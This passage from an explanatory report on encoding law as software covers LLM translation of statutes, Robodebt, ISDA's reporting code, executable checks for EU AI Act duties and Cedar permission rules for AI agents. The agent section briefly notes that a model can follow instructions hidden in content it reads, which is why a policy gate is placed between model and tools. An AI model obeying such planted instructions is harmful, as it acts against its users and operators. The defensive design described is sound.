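The teams were small and had at most five hours, so the results apply better to short projects than to the work of a tax authority. They also don't test Catala, since the participants wrote ordinary web applications. But they cast doubt on the idea that adding a lawyer to the team is enough. The successful mixed team worked differently from the rest. The law student learned how the code was organised and wrote instructions with explicit "if" and "else" branches, while the programmer kept asking about the law. Catala's layout is meant to encourage this kind of exchange. Regulators may need to join it too, since Burdon (2024) distinguishes computational, legal and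 regulatory ways of interpreting the same obligation.

### Language models as encoders

Language models make encoding rules much cheaper, and several groups have tested how well the models do it. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes four experiments on food assistance and Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The researchers asked models about specific policies, had them summarise rules in a machine-readable form, and tried to improve the generated code by giving the models relevant documents or extra training. (The next section covers models that extract rules from AI policy.)

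*Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala after seeing a few examples, and 88.8% of the resulting code was syntactically valid. Newer models would probably do better, but syntactically valid code can still calculate the wrong amount.

In *Time as Structure* (2026), a model wrote Catala programs to recalculate dates that another system had derived from legal documents. Of the 45 programs, 40 ran, but the comparison was limited because the two systems described a common field in only 19 documents. Where both gave the same kind of value, they agreed 14 times and disagreed six times. One disagreement revealed a duration that the original system had misread because of a scanning error. Agreement was less informative, because both systems could start from the same misread date.

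Testing only the final answer can also miss errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines the reference programs of DeonticBench, a test of legal reasoning. In one tax case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and omits Alice. Its total of $4,000 is still correct, so the benchmark's scorer accepts the answer. Fixing only the double counting would reduce the exemption to $2,000, and the program would then fail the test. For a taxpayer with no dependants, the original program would give no exemption.

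More varied test cases would catch that mistake. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* also describes 2026 work by Vernie and Grabmair, who found a good way to choose such cases. They had models formalise the same EU provisions, then used a logic solver to search for situations in which the versions gave different answers. Experts could then focus on those situations. The solver can't find errors that all the versions share, so it would still be worth having experts check some cases where the models agree.

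### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated an unlawful rule. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods, often a full year. Robodebt spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system could raise a debt.

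Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Mia is unemployed for the first half of the year. She truthfully reports no income and receives 13 payments of $500, or $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 that year (13 × $2,000) and owes the government nothing.

Averaging divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that Mia earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Her benefit for each of the 13 fortnights should then have been

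$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100.

The system calculates that she was overpaid $400 each time and sends her a bill for 13 × $400 = $5,200. Averaging would have worked for somebody with steady earnings, but people often claim welfare because their earnings are unsteady.

The published totals differ partly because they measure different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. A class action followed, and the New Daily says the government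 settled it for $1.2 billion in 2020, although some academic accounts put the figure above $1.8 billion. The government also reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report.

The Royal Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable".

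The arithmetic in Mia's case is correct, and an auditor who checked only whether the software followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong. The error was assuming that a person earned their average income in every fortnight. When a caseworker makes that mistake, it affects their own files, and a colleague who handles similar cases differently may notice. Software repeats it in every case that meets the same conditions, so there is no inconsistency to notice. Supporters of coded rules rightly value consistency, but here it also meant that one bad rule affected hundreds of thousands of people.

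Officials share the blame with the programmers because they chose averaging. The New Daily reports evidence to the inquiry that bureaucrats ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. Writing the code beneath the relevant sections of the statute, as in Catala, would probably have made the problem more obvious, because no section would have matched the averaging step. Comparing a few hundred proposed debts with people's payslips would probably have exposed it too. Either check would have helped only if someone with the power to stop the scheme had been willing to act on the result.

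### One shared reading of the rules for derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Financial firms have to report their derivatives trades to databases called trade repositories, so that regulators can monitor risk. If each firm codes the reporting rules separately, two banks may describe the same trade differently. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, is trying to prevent this with Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR). Firms agree on one interpretation of the rules, and ISDA publishes it as code.

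Suppose two banks agree to a swap, a contract to exchange interest payments calculated on an amount that starts at €10 million and falls to €8 million after a year. A rule requires each bank to report "the amount" in the second year. One reports the original €10 million and the other reports the current €8 million. If both use the same code to apply the rule, they report the same figure.

DRR relies on the Common Domain Model, an open-source standard for describing financial products, trades and the events in a trade's life. This makes derivatives reporting much easier to code than welfare or bankruptcy law, because firms already record amounts, currencies, dates and parties, and the model gives each a defined field. The code mostly selects, converts and combines these fields. It rarely has to interpret a term like "undue hardship", although the swap example shows that even a numerical field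 can leave room for interpretation.

Some firms build the data model into their trading systems, while others add it after the trade or convert their data just before reporting, according to ISDA's (2025) interviews with people in the industry. The French bank Natixis CIB adopted DRR in April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026). The London Stock Exchange Group has built it into TradeAgent, its platform for processing trades. PostTrade 360's *ISDA and DTCC align on MIFID/MIFIR reporting* describes a plan to extend DRR to the transaction reporting rules that the EU and Britain expect to phase in during 2027.

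The firms that ISDA interviewed reported better data and high acceptance rates at the trade repositories. This is useful to firms, which have to correct and resend rejected reports. But a repository can accept a well-formed report with the wrong amount, so the acceptance rate is mainly evidence about form. The interviews are also not independent evidence, because ISDA promotes the system.

A shared reading can also hide errors, as consistency did in Robodebt. When the two banks in the example report different amounts, a regulator can tell that at least one of them has misread the rule. If both use the same code and its reading is wrong, the amounts match and the regulator gets no such warning. The danger is smaller here because banks, unlike Mia, can afford experts to inspect and challenge the interpretation. A correction can also reach every user, as with CLARISSA's shared theories, though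 each firm still has to install the new version.

Regulators have shown interest in the general idea. ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting* (2022) describes several projects that policy-makers started with firms. *ISDA backs ESMA's historic 'report once' framework* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ISDA, an industry body, supported a plan by the EU's securities regulator to simplify reporting and promised that DRR would keep developing to help carry out the EU's rules. However, it is unclear whether any regulator has endorsed ISDA's code as a correct reading of the law.

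ISDA is also developing AI agents that would turn rule changes into code and explain why the coders made particular choices, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026). The explanations could be more useful than the faster coding, because a regulator who knows that DRR uses the current amount of a swap, and why, can judge whether that is right without reading the program.

### When the text and the code conflict

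When a statute and the program that implements it conflict, the statute ordinarily prevails, because a legislature enacted it and courts decide what it means, while the program is somebody's interpretation. In Robodebt, a court ruling overrode what the software had calculated, but it came more than four years after the scheme began, and many people had paid by then. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may in practice have to accept the program's result.

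An agency can't ask Australian courts to certify its program before using it, because they decide actual disputes and don't give advisory opinions. A later judgment may also change the accepted meaning of a word in a statute, so a program that was correct can become out of date even if the statute hasn't changed.

A legislature could instead enact the code itself. People would then know exactly which calculation applied, and the official program could not differ from the law. But bugs would also become law. If Parliament had enacted the faulty rule about abandoned babies, a court that wanted to grant them citizenship would have had to overrule the binding code. Most citizens and many judges would also find the law harder to read.

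Drafting the text and the code together, with the text still binding, seems more promising. Before the law passed, the drafters of the invented family benefit would have to decide which year's income counts, and they could still add the answer to Article 2. They could also protect people who relied on the official program. For example, if a coding error led the agency to pay a family €360 a month instead of €180, the law could let the agency correct future payments without reclaiming what it had already paid.

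## The EU AI Act as executable checks

The EU's AI Act came without official code, so companies and researchers are writing their own. They face the same problem the bankruptcy teams had with "undue hardship", but the Act contains much more such wording. The duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect yet, so no court has interpreted them.

### The duties and their dates

High-risk systems include AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing credit applications or identifying people by their faces. They also include AI in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements for these systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that each of these articles has at least one phrase that needs judgement.

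| Article | Duty in brief | A phrase that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Meet the requirements below, given the system's purpose | "generally acknowledged state of the art" |
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Use suitable data and examine it for bias | "sufficiently representative" |
| 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it up to date | "clear and comprehensive" |
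| 12 | Record events automatically | "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| 13 | Give users the information they need | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | Allow people to oversee the system | "effectively overseen" |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | "appropriate level" |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. They will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to technical standards being late and national authorities being set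 up late.

### Keeping logs for six months

Article 19 is among the easiest provisions to code. It requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other EU or national law may set a different period. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have a matching duty under Article 26. In pseudocode, the provider's check might be:

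```
check_log_retention(system):
    if the provider does not control the logs:   return NOT_APPLICABLE
    if another law sets a different period:      return ASK_A_LAWYER
    for each log:
        if deletion_date < creation_date + 6 calendar months:
            return FAIL
    return PASS
```

The programmer has few choices to make here, though counting days can cause errors, as with the two-year rule in Catala. Six calendar months last at least 181 days, so a storage system that deletes logs after 180 days always deletes them too early.

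The check covers only the six-month minimum. Article 19 also requires keeping logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. If a lender's customers tend to complain about a year after a refusal, six months is probably too short, but the check will pass. It also ignores what the logs contain, so a folder of empty files would pass. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging that makes a system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. For most systems, someone has to decide which events to log to meet that requirement. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 12 lists minimum contents that a program can easily check for, such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result.

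### Two tests of human oversight

Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. No program can test directly whether a system is "effectively overseen", so the programmer has to choose a measurable proxy.

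Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to grant loans. It handles 1,200 applications a day, and four employees must confirm or change every recommendation. One programmer checks whether the controls exist:

```
oversight_controls(system):
    PASS if a named reviewer confirmed every decision
        and every reviewer has completed the training
        and the override and stop buttons work
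```

Another programmer measures whether the reviewers catch mistakes. Over a month, the bank adds 50 invented applications with clearly wrong recommendations to the queue:

```
oversight_results(system):
    PASS if reviewers corrected at least 80% of the planted errors
```

The bank's records for the month are as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions confirmed by a named reviewer | 100% |
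| Reviewers who completed the training | 4 of 4 |
| Override and stop buttons | Working |
| Planted errors corrected | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The system passes the first test but unsurprisingly fails the second, since four people working seven hours a day have 84 seconds for each application.

Article 14 supports both tests. The first follows its provisions on overriding and stopping the system. The second follows its provision on automation bias and its stated aim for oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks. The second result seems much more informative about whether oversight works at this bank, but it isn't clear that the provider has broken Article 14, which concerns how the provider designs the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so the failure may be the bank's fault for hiring too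 few reviewers, and the same software might pass with eight more.

The programmer could require both tests, but would still have to justify the figure of 80%. A system that recommends cancer treatment presumably needs a higher one. Some companies might prefer to measure how often reviewers override the system, since that needs no planted errors. The override rate alone is a poor proxy, because a rate near zero could mean either that the system is almost always right or that nobody is reading the applications, and reviewers could meet a minimum rate by changing decisions at random.

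For remote biometric identification, the legislators chose a proxy themselves. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. A program can count two confirmations from different accounts, but it can't detect whether the second person examined the images or copied the first person's answer.

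Accuracy requirements are easier to turn into code than oversight requirements. Under Article 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so a program can compare that figure with the latest test result. If the instructions state 92% and the system now scores 89%, the check fails. The check can't determine whether 92% was an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which Article 15 also requires. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, so providers have to choose some numbers even if they don't automate any checks.

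### Rules extracted by a language model

Writing such checks by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the first step. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, December 2025) presents Policy-to-Tests, a pipeline that uses language models to turn policy documents into structured rules. It splits a document into paragraphs and looks for those that seem to impose a duty. A model then extracts the rules into a fixed format, and later steps check for problems such as a missing scope and make small repairs. The pipeline can also translate the rules into logic and use a solver to find contradictions, such as one rule requiring what another forbids. It then merges duplicates, and a model decides whether each rule has an objective test.

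In a simplified version of this format, the rule on logs might look like this:

```
source:       AI Act, Article 19(1)
actor:        provider
requirement:  keep automatic logs for at least six months
conditions:   the provider controls the logs
exceptions:   other EU or national law provides otherwise
testable:     yes
evidence:     log check, configuration check
```

The requirement, conditions and exceptions are ordinary sentences in labelled fields, much like the descriptions in an OSCAL plan. Datla and colleagues describe the rules as material for other tools rather than tests in themselves, so a person or another model still has to write the code that compares the dates. The example also leaves out the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" and looks complete without them. Dropped qualifiers are one of the recurring failures they report, along with cross-reference errors and confusion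 between "may", "should" and "shall".

To test the pipeline, they built a gold set of human answers to compare its output against. Two people annotated each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement, measured with kappa or a similar scale, was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.76 on whether a rule was testable, but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied to. Agreement was higher than among the people who encoded copyright law from scratch, but these annotators were filling in a form, which leaves less room to differ.

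The gold set may not be fully independent of the pipeline. For each of the four documents in the table below, it contains exactly as many rules as the pipeline extracted after removing duplicates, which would be very unlikely if the annotators had worked only from the text.

| Document | Rules extracted | Rules judged testable | Gold passages for which the pipeline found a rule | Similarity of content to the gold set (0 to 1) |
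|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8 to 15 | 51 | 33.3% | 55% | 0.24 |
| NIST's AI risk framework (selected parts) | 117 | 43.6% | 71% | 0.26 |
| US health privacy rule | 77 | 85.7% | 76% | 0.26 |
| Microsoft's responsible AI standard | 140 | 75.0% | 75% | 0.30 |

The pipeline did worst on the AI Act, where it found a rule for only 11 of 20 passages on average. This estimate is rough because there were so few passages, and the reported range is 35% to 75%. The rules also differed a lot in content from the human versions. Even if the similarity score counts missed passages as zero, the average for the passages the pipeline found would be only about 0.44. These figures don't fit well with the paper's abstract, which describes the rules as closely matching strong human baselines.

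Better models would help. In a separate comparison, apparently on Microsoft's standard, GPT-4o-mini found a rule for 80% of passages and the newer GPT-5-mini for 94%. The similarity score also rose, but only from 0.29 to 0.39. As with the copyright encodings, a rule with a low score isn't necessarily wrong.

The pipeline processed Articles 8 to 15 in roughly an hour for about $3.50, while Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator would need four to seven hours. A company can easily afford a few hours of a lawyer's time for a list of its legal duties, so the savings matter more for long documents or frequent revisions. The more useful result may be that the model itself classified only 17 of the 51 rules from the Act as having an objective test.

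### Benchmarks as an interpretation of the Act

Policy-to-Tests starts with the legal text and works towards a test. COMPL-AI (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts with people interpreting the Act as technical requirements for language models. It then matches those requirements to benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions. Tests of 12 prominent models found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, both in the models and in the available benchmarks. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

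Articles 8 to 15 apply to a system with an intended purpose, and the same model might be part of a loan system, a medical device and a recipe app. (The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the later section on frontier models covers their safety cases.) Anyone can run a benchmark and compare models on the same scale, but a high score on general questions about fairness is weak evidence that a bank's loan system treats applicants fairly, because the bank adds its own instructions, data and procedures.

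The results from Policy-to-Tests suggest a further limit. The pipeline tagged each testable rule with the kinds of evidence that could verify it, such as logs, settings or data. It tagged 31 rules from the health privacy document as testable by giving the system an input and examining its output, which is how benchmarks usually work, but none from the AI Act. A model assigned these tags, and it was surely too strict about Article 15, since accuracy can be measured from outputs. Still, most of the eight articles are about what the provider does, such as managing risks, documenting the system and choosing data, and a benchmark can't show whether the provider did those things.

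Combining scores loses more information. If a model scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 on three fairness tests and the suite reports the average, the reader sees a respectable 0.80, even though the 0.55 might concern the only group that matters for a particular use.

### Checks in the development pipeline

In *Governance-as-Code*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 criteria in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. The criteria cover data, outputs, oversight, robustness, risks and logs. They are checked when engineers change the system, when they release it and while it operates, and each pass produces a record indexed by article of the Act.

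Paul and Nandy argue that Articles 8 to 15 were written for systems that predict or classify, and that they fit generative models badly in seven places.

| Problem | Article | Why generative models cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Variable output | 10 | The same input can produce different answers |
| Training data | 11 | Nobody can document every item in a web-sized dataset |
| Continuous change | 9 | Quality can fall without an update that triggers a new assessment |
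| Speed | 14 | Agents can act faster than people can supervise them |
| Robustness | 15 | The possible outputs have no limit |
| Emergent risks | 9 | New abilities may not be traceable to a component |
| Fairness | 10 | Free text has no fixed right answer to count errors against |

Not all of these are gaps in the law. According to the slides for the talk, a company that builds on someone else's model can rely on the model provider's summary of the training data and document the data it controls. Despite a common misconception, the Act doesn't require the company to document each item the model was trained on.

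Paul and Nandy's example of continuous change is more convincing than their explanation of it. In the example, a chatbot answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Engineers rebuild the search index, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. The model hasn't changed, so according to Paul and Nandy this doesn't count as the "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. They blame Article 9 for being built around a single audit, but it calls for a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular review. A provider that failed to notice the increase for months would probably have broken Article 9 as it stands. The Act doesn't specify how the provider should notice, and an automatic check is a good way to do so.

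For robustness, a new version has to reach a threshold:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_floor is an absolute minimum, τ_baseline is an earlier score and δ is the decline the company will tolerate. With a floor of 0.80, a baseline of 0.91 and a tolerance of 0.03, the threshold is 0.88. A version that scores 0.86 fails even though it is above the floor, which is useful early warning. However, if the company resets the baseline at every release, the score can fall from 0.91 to 0.88, then 0.85, then 0.82, without failing once. After that only the floor limits further decline, so it matters whether 0.80 is an "appropriate level" of robustness, which the formula can't determine. Paul and Nandy do require a record of each number and its source, so an auditor can at least find and question the choice.

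The checks were tested on two company systems, an advisory chatbot that handles 12,000 queries a day and a content generator that produces 3,500 items a day. A manual audit by experts had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the generator. The automated checks found all 12, including three serious enough to lead to penalties, and took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit.

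This result is promising but small. The people who designed the checks also ran the test, and the slides don't give the number of false alarms. If the designers already knew the audit's findings when they wrote the criteria, finding the same problems again would be much less impressive. The claim to cover all 43 criteria means little, because the designers wrote the list. The abstract of *Governance-as-Code* also compares the checks with documentation tools such as Google's Model Cards, which missed all 12 problems, but the slides acknowledge that those tools describe a system and were never meant to block its release. The content generator isn't a high-risk system, so Articles 8 to 15 don't apply to it, and only the chatbot tests the encoding of those articles.

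### Few trials in real use

A trial on two systems is small by the standards of most fields, but many similar proposals have been tested less. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, November 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to build responsible AI principles into working systems, including many that encode rules from the AI Act and similar laws. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer show long-term use in production. Human oversight received relatively little attention, which is consistent with Article 14 being hard to turn into code.

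The two people who screened the papers often disagreed about which ones qualified (kappa was only 0.28 at the full-text stage), so another pair might have chosen a different set of 44. The general finding probably still holds, because the reviewers deliberately favoured studies with implementation details and evaluations, and the share with a long trial is likely to be even smaller among all published proposals.

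The studies in the review also suggest why adoption is slow. One examined 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged technical information, such as training metrics, and rarely recorded fairness or performance for particular groups. Without those records, an automated bias check has no data to evaluate. Another study, of 53,925 repositories, found that developers readily adopt simple tools for tracking experiments but are much slower to adopt tools that monitor a system after release. A company that wants to automate its compliance may therefore have to put most of its effort into collecting the data.

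Monitoring in real use is possible, though. One of the 44 studies describes an American College of Radiology registry that tracks the performance of medical imaging AI at several healthcare facilities. The registry uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's predictions, and clinical staff can review the disagreements. The registry measures performance rather than legal compliance, but a provider could use similar data to check the accuracy it has promised.

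### What a pass is worth in law

None of these tools can certify that a system complies with the Act. A passed check is evidence that a provider can include in the technical documentation required by Article 11 and show to authorities on request. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the check matches the legal duty.

A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carries more weight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it complies with a legal duty to the extent that the standard covers that duty.

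The first such standard for the Act is EN 18286, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management system, which is the set of policies and procedures a company uses to control its work. Following the standard doesn't establish that a particular loan system is accurate or that people can oversee it effectively. If a later standard specified an exact test for accuracy, and the Commission accepted that standard, a program that ran the test correctly would have legal value. The standard would settle the encoding gap for everyone who uses it, whether or not it did so well, as ISDA's shared code does for banks.

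Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit, the provider does this itself. The provider of a biometric system can choose to do the same if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have approved. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own legislation.

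Self-assessment makes the quality of coded checks more important. A lender's supplier might choose the proxy for oversight, write the test, run it and sign the declaration of conformity without any outsider reviewing the proxy. FedRAMP is more independent because an outside assessor must review the provider's queries. An authority can demand the documents later, but might do so only after something has gone wrong.

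### Scores and legal judgement

Coding the Act is useful even if the checks have no legal force. A provider that updates its chatbot every week can't commission a 72-hour audit each time, but it can run the same tests on every version and find out within hours if invented answers have doubled. Structured rules also make changes in the law easier to follow. One example in the Policy-to-Tests paper merges two rules from Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The Omnibus has since deleted that paragraph and moved its content to a new Article 4a. Because every rule records its source, a program can list those that cite the deleted paragraph. A lawyer would then notice that the new article also lets deployers, and providers of other AI systems, use such data under the same conditions, so a rule that names only providers of high-risk systems is out of date.

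The main objection is that scores may replace legal judgement. Suppose a provider decides that a loan system is accurate enough if it is right at least 90% of the time. The system assesses 10,000 applications and gets 800 wrong, so it passes with 92%. Of the 10,000 applicants, 500 have a credit history from abroad, and the system gets 300 of them wrong. Its error rate is 60% for this group and about 5% for everyone else. A lawyer asked whether this accuracy is "appropriate" would want to know which applicants the errors affect. Somebody who reads "Article 15: pass" in a report might never ask. The provider also has a reason not to ask, because it has met its own target.

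Once somebody has thought of a group, a programmer can add a test for it, and the check will then catch the same problem in every later version. That is an advantage over a lawyer who reads the file once. But somebody still has to think of the groups, and that is the judgement the original test replaced. Article 9 has the same difficulty, because it requires remaining risks to be "judged to be acceptable", and a score can settle that only if someone has already decided how much risk to accept.

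Compliance reports would be more useful if they included the duties that have no test. If a provider coded the 17 testable rules that Policy-to-Tests extracted and passed them all, its dashboard could accurately show a 100% pass rate. A more complete display would show 17 rules passed and 34 awaiting a person's decision, with the name of the person responsible for each.

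## Permission rules enforced on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out with a tool, and the model reads the result before proposing the next action. An agent in customer service might look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. A company that lets an agent spend money needs a check before every action, as well as the checks it runs when it changes or releases the system. In one respect this check is easier to write than most of those for the AI Act, because a program can compare the amount of a refund with a limit directly, while it needs a proxy to test whether a system is "effectively overseen".

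### Between the agent and its tools

The model can't issue a refund. It produces text requesting one, and other software calls the payment system. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the control belongs between the model and the payment system. Designers should treat the model as untrusted because it can make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in something it reads. A line in the model's prompt such as "never refund more than $500" works only if the model obeys it. Checks inside each tool are more reliable, but an auditor may struggle to find them all across dozens of tools.

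AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, puts a gateway between agents and tools. Customers can attach a policy engine to the gateway, a feature that became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway sends each proposed action to the engine and calls the tool only if the engine allows the action. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed.

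| Part | What it identifies | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | The signed-in user the agent is working for |
| Action | What they want to do | Process a refund |
| Resource | What they want to do it to | The gateway that leads to the refund tool |
| Context | The circumstances | $400, order 1182 |

Suppose a support agent may refund up to $500. In Cedar, with shortened names, the rule might be:

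```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

AWS's sample rule uses `<` instead of `<=`, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. Someone translating "up to $500" into a rule has to notice the difference.

Open Policy Agent, the engine Paul and Nandy used for the AI Act, does a similar job for a wider range of decisions. Cedar is deliberately narrower, with no loops and no way to store anything between requests. According to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the language, these limits make it possible to analyse policies exhaustively.

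### Denied unless a rule permits it

Cedar decides each request in three steps:

1. If any `forbid` rule matches, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Suppose the company also forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order. A $400 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both rules, so Cedar denies it at the first step. A $600 refund on a new order matches neither rule, so Cedar denies it at the third step.

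Denial by default means that if a developer connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. This is a form of negation as failure, which would have wrongly refused citizenship to abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act program. It suits agent permissions much better, because a missing rule usually leads to a user complaint instead of an unauthorised payment.

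Cedar's guide *How Cedar authorization works* explains that prohibitions override permissions so that people can understand each prohibition by itself. A finance team, for example, can forbid refunds after 90 days and know that no permission another team writes later will allow them. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

Cedar's treatment of errors is more debatable. It skips any rule that causes an error, for example by referring to a field that doesn't exist. The designers considered denying the request instead, but then a mistake in the 101st rule could stop an application that had worked well with 100. The disadvantage of skipping is that Cedar may allow a request that the skipped rule was meant to prohibit. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks rules against a schema before anyone uses them, which would catch a misspelt field name. In the drone case, a misspelt constraint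 never matched anything, and there was no warning.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Companies change their rules often, and a small edit can have a surprising effect. AWS gives the example of an agent that may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then narrows the exception to orders that also have more than 200 items. The agent can now discount orders of 50 to 200 items that include a limited-edition product, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rule.

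Software checks this by translating both versions into logical formulas. Let q be the quantity and L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product.

Old: q ≥ 50 and not L

New: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

The software then asks an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, whether the new version allows any request that the old one denied. The formula for such a request is "New and not Old", which simplifies to

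L and 50 ≤ q ≤ 200.

This describes every newly allowed request, and AWS gives an order of 73 items as an example. The solver also checks "Old and not New", which no values can satisfy, so the new policy still allows every request the old one did. The new policy is therefore strictly more permissive, although the edit appeared to make it stricter. A tester who tried limited-edition orders of 40 and 300 items would have seen no change, because both versions deny both orders.

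If neither formula has a solution, the two policies are equivalent. If both have solutions, each policy allows something that the other denies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a developer who splits one long rule for a photo-sharing application into three shorter ones for readability. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive, because a new prohibition on viewing private photos also applies to the photos' owners.

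The analysis is fast enough to run at every edit. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports tests of a demonstration tool on eight sample applications. Typical queries took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications, such as one rule that made another redundant.

AgentCore also applies the analysis to rules that a language model drafts from plain English. Software first checks that a draft refers to real tools and parameters. The solver then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, such as requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". AWS says this makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

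These checks would not catch a draft that allows refunds up to $5,000 instead of $500, because the rule is valid and allows some requests while denying others. Comparing the draft with an earlier version would reveal the change, but a first draft has no earlier version, so somebody has to read it.

### What Lean has established about Cedar

Amazon's engineers modeled Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved several properties of the model. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven, including that a prohibition always overrides a permission, that Cedar denies a request if no rule permits it, that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, and that a rule accepted by the validator never causes a type error.

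The proofs are about the Lean model, but applications run a separate version written in the programming language Rust. The model has about 1,700 lines and the Rust version about 15,700, partly because it includes optimisations and useful error messages. The team thought that tools for proving things about Rust weren't ready for a program like this, and that running the Lean code itself would make faults hard to debug. Instead, they use software that runs millions of randomly generated policies and requests through both versions every day and reports any disagreement.

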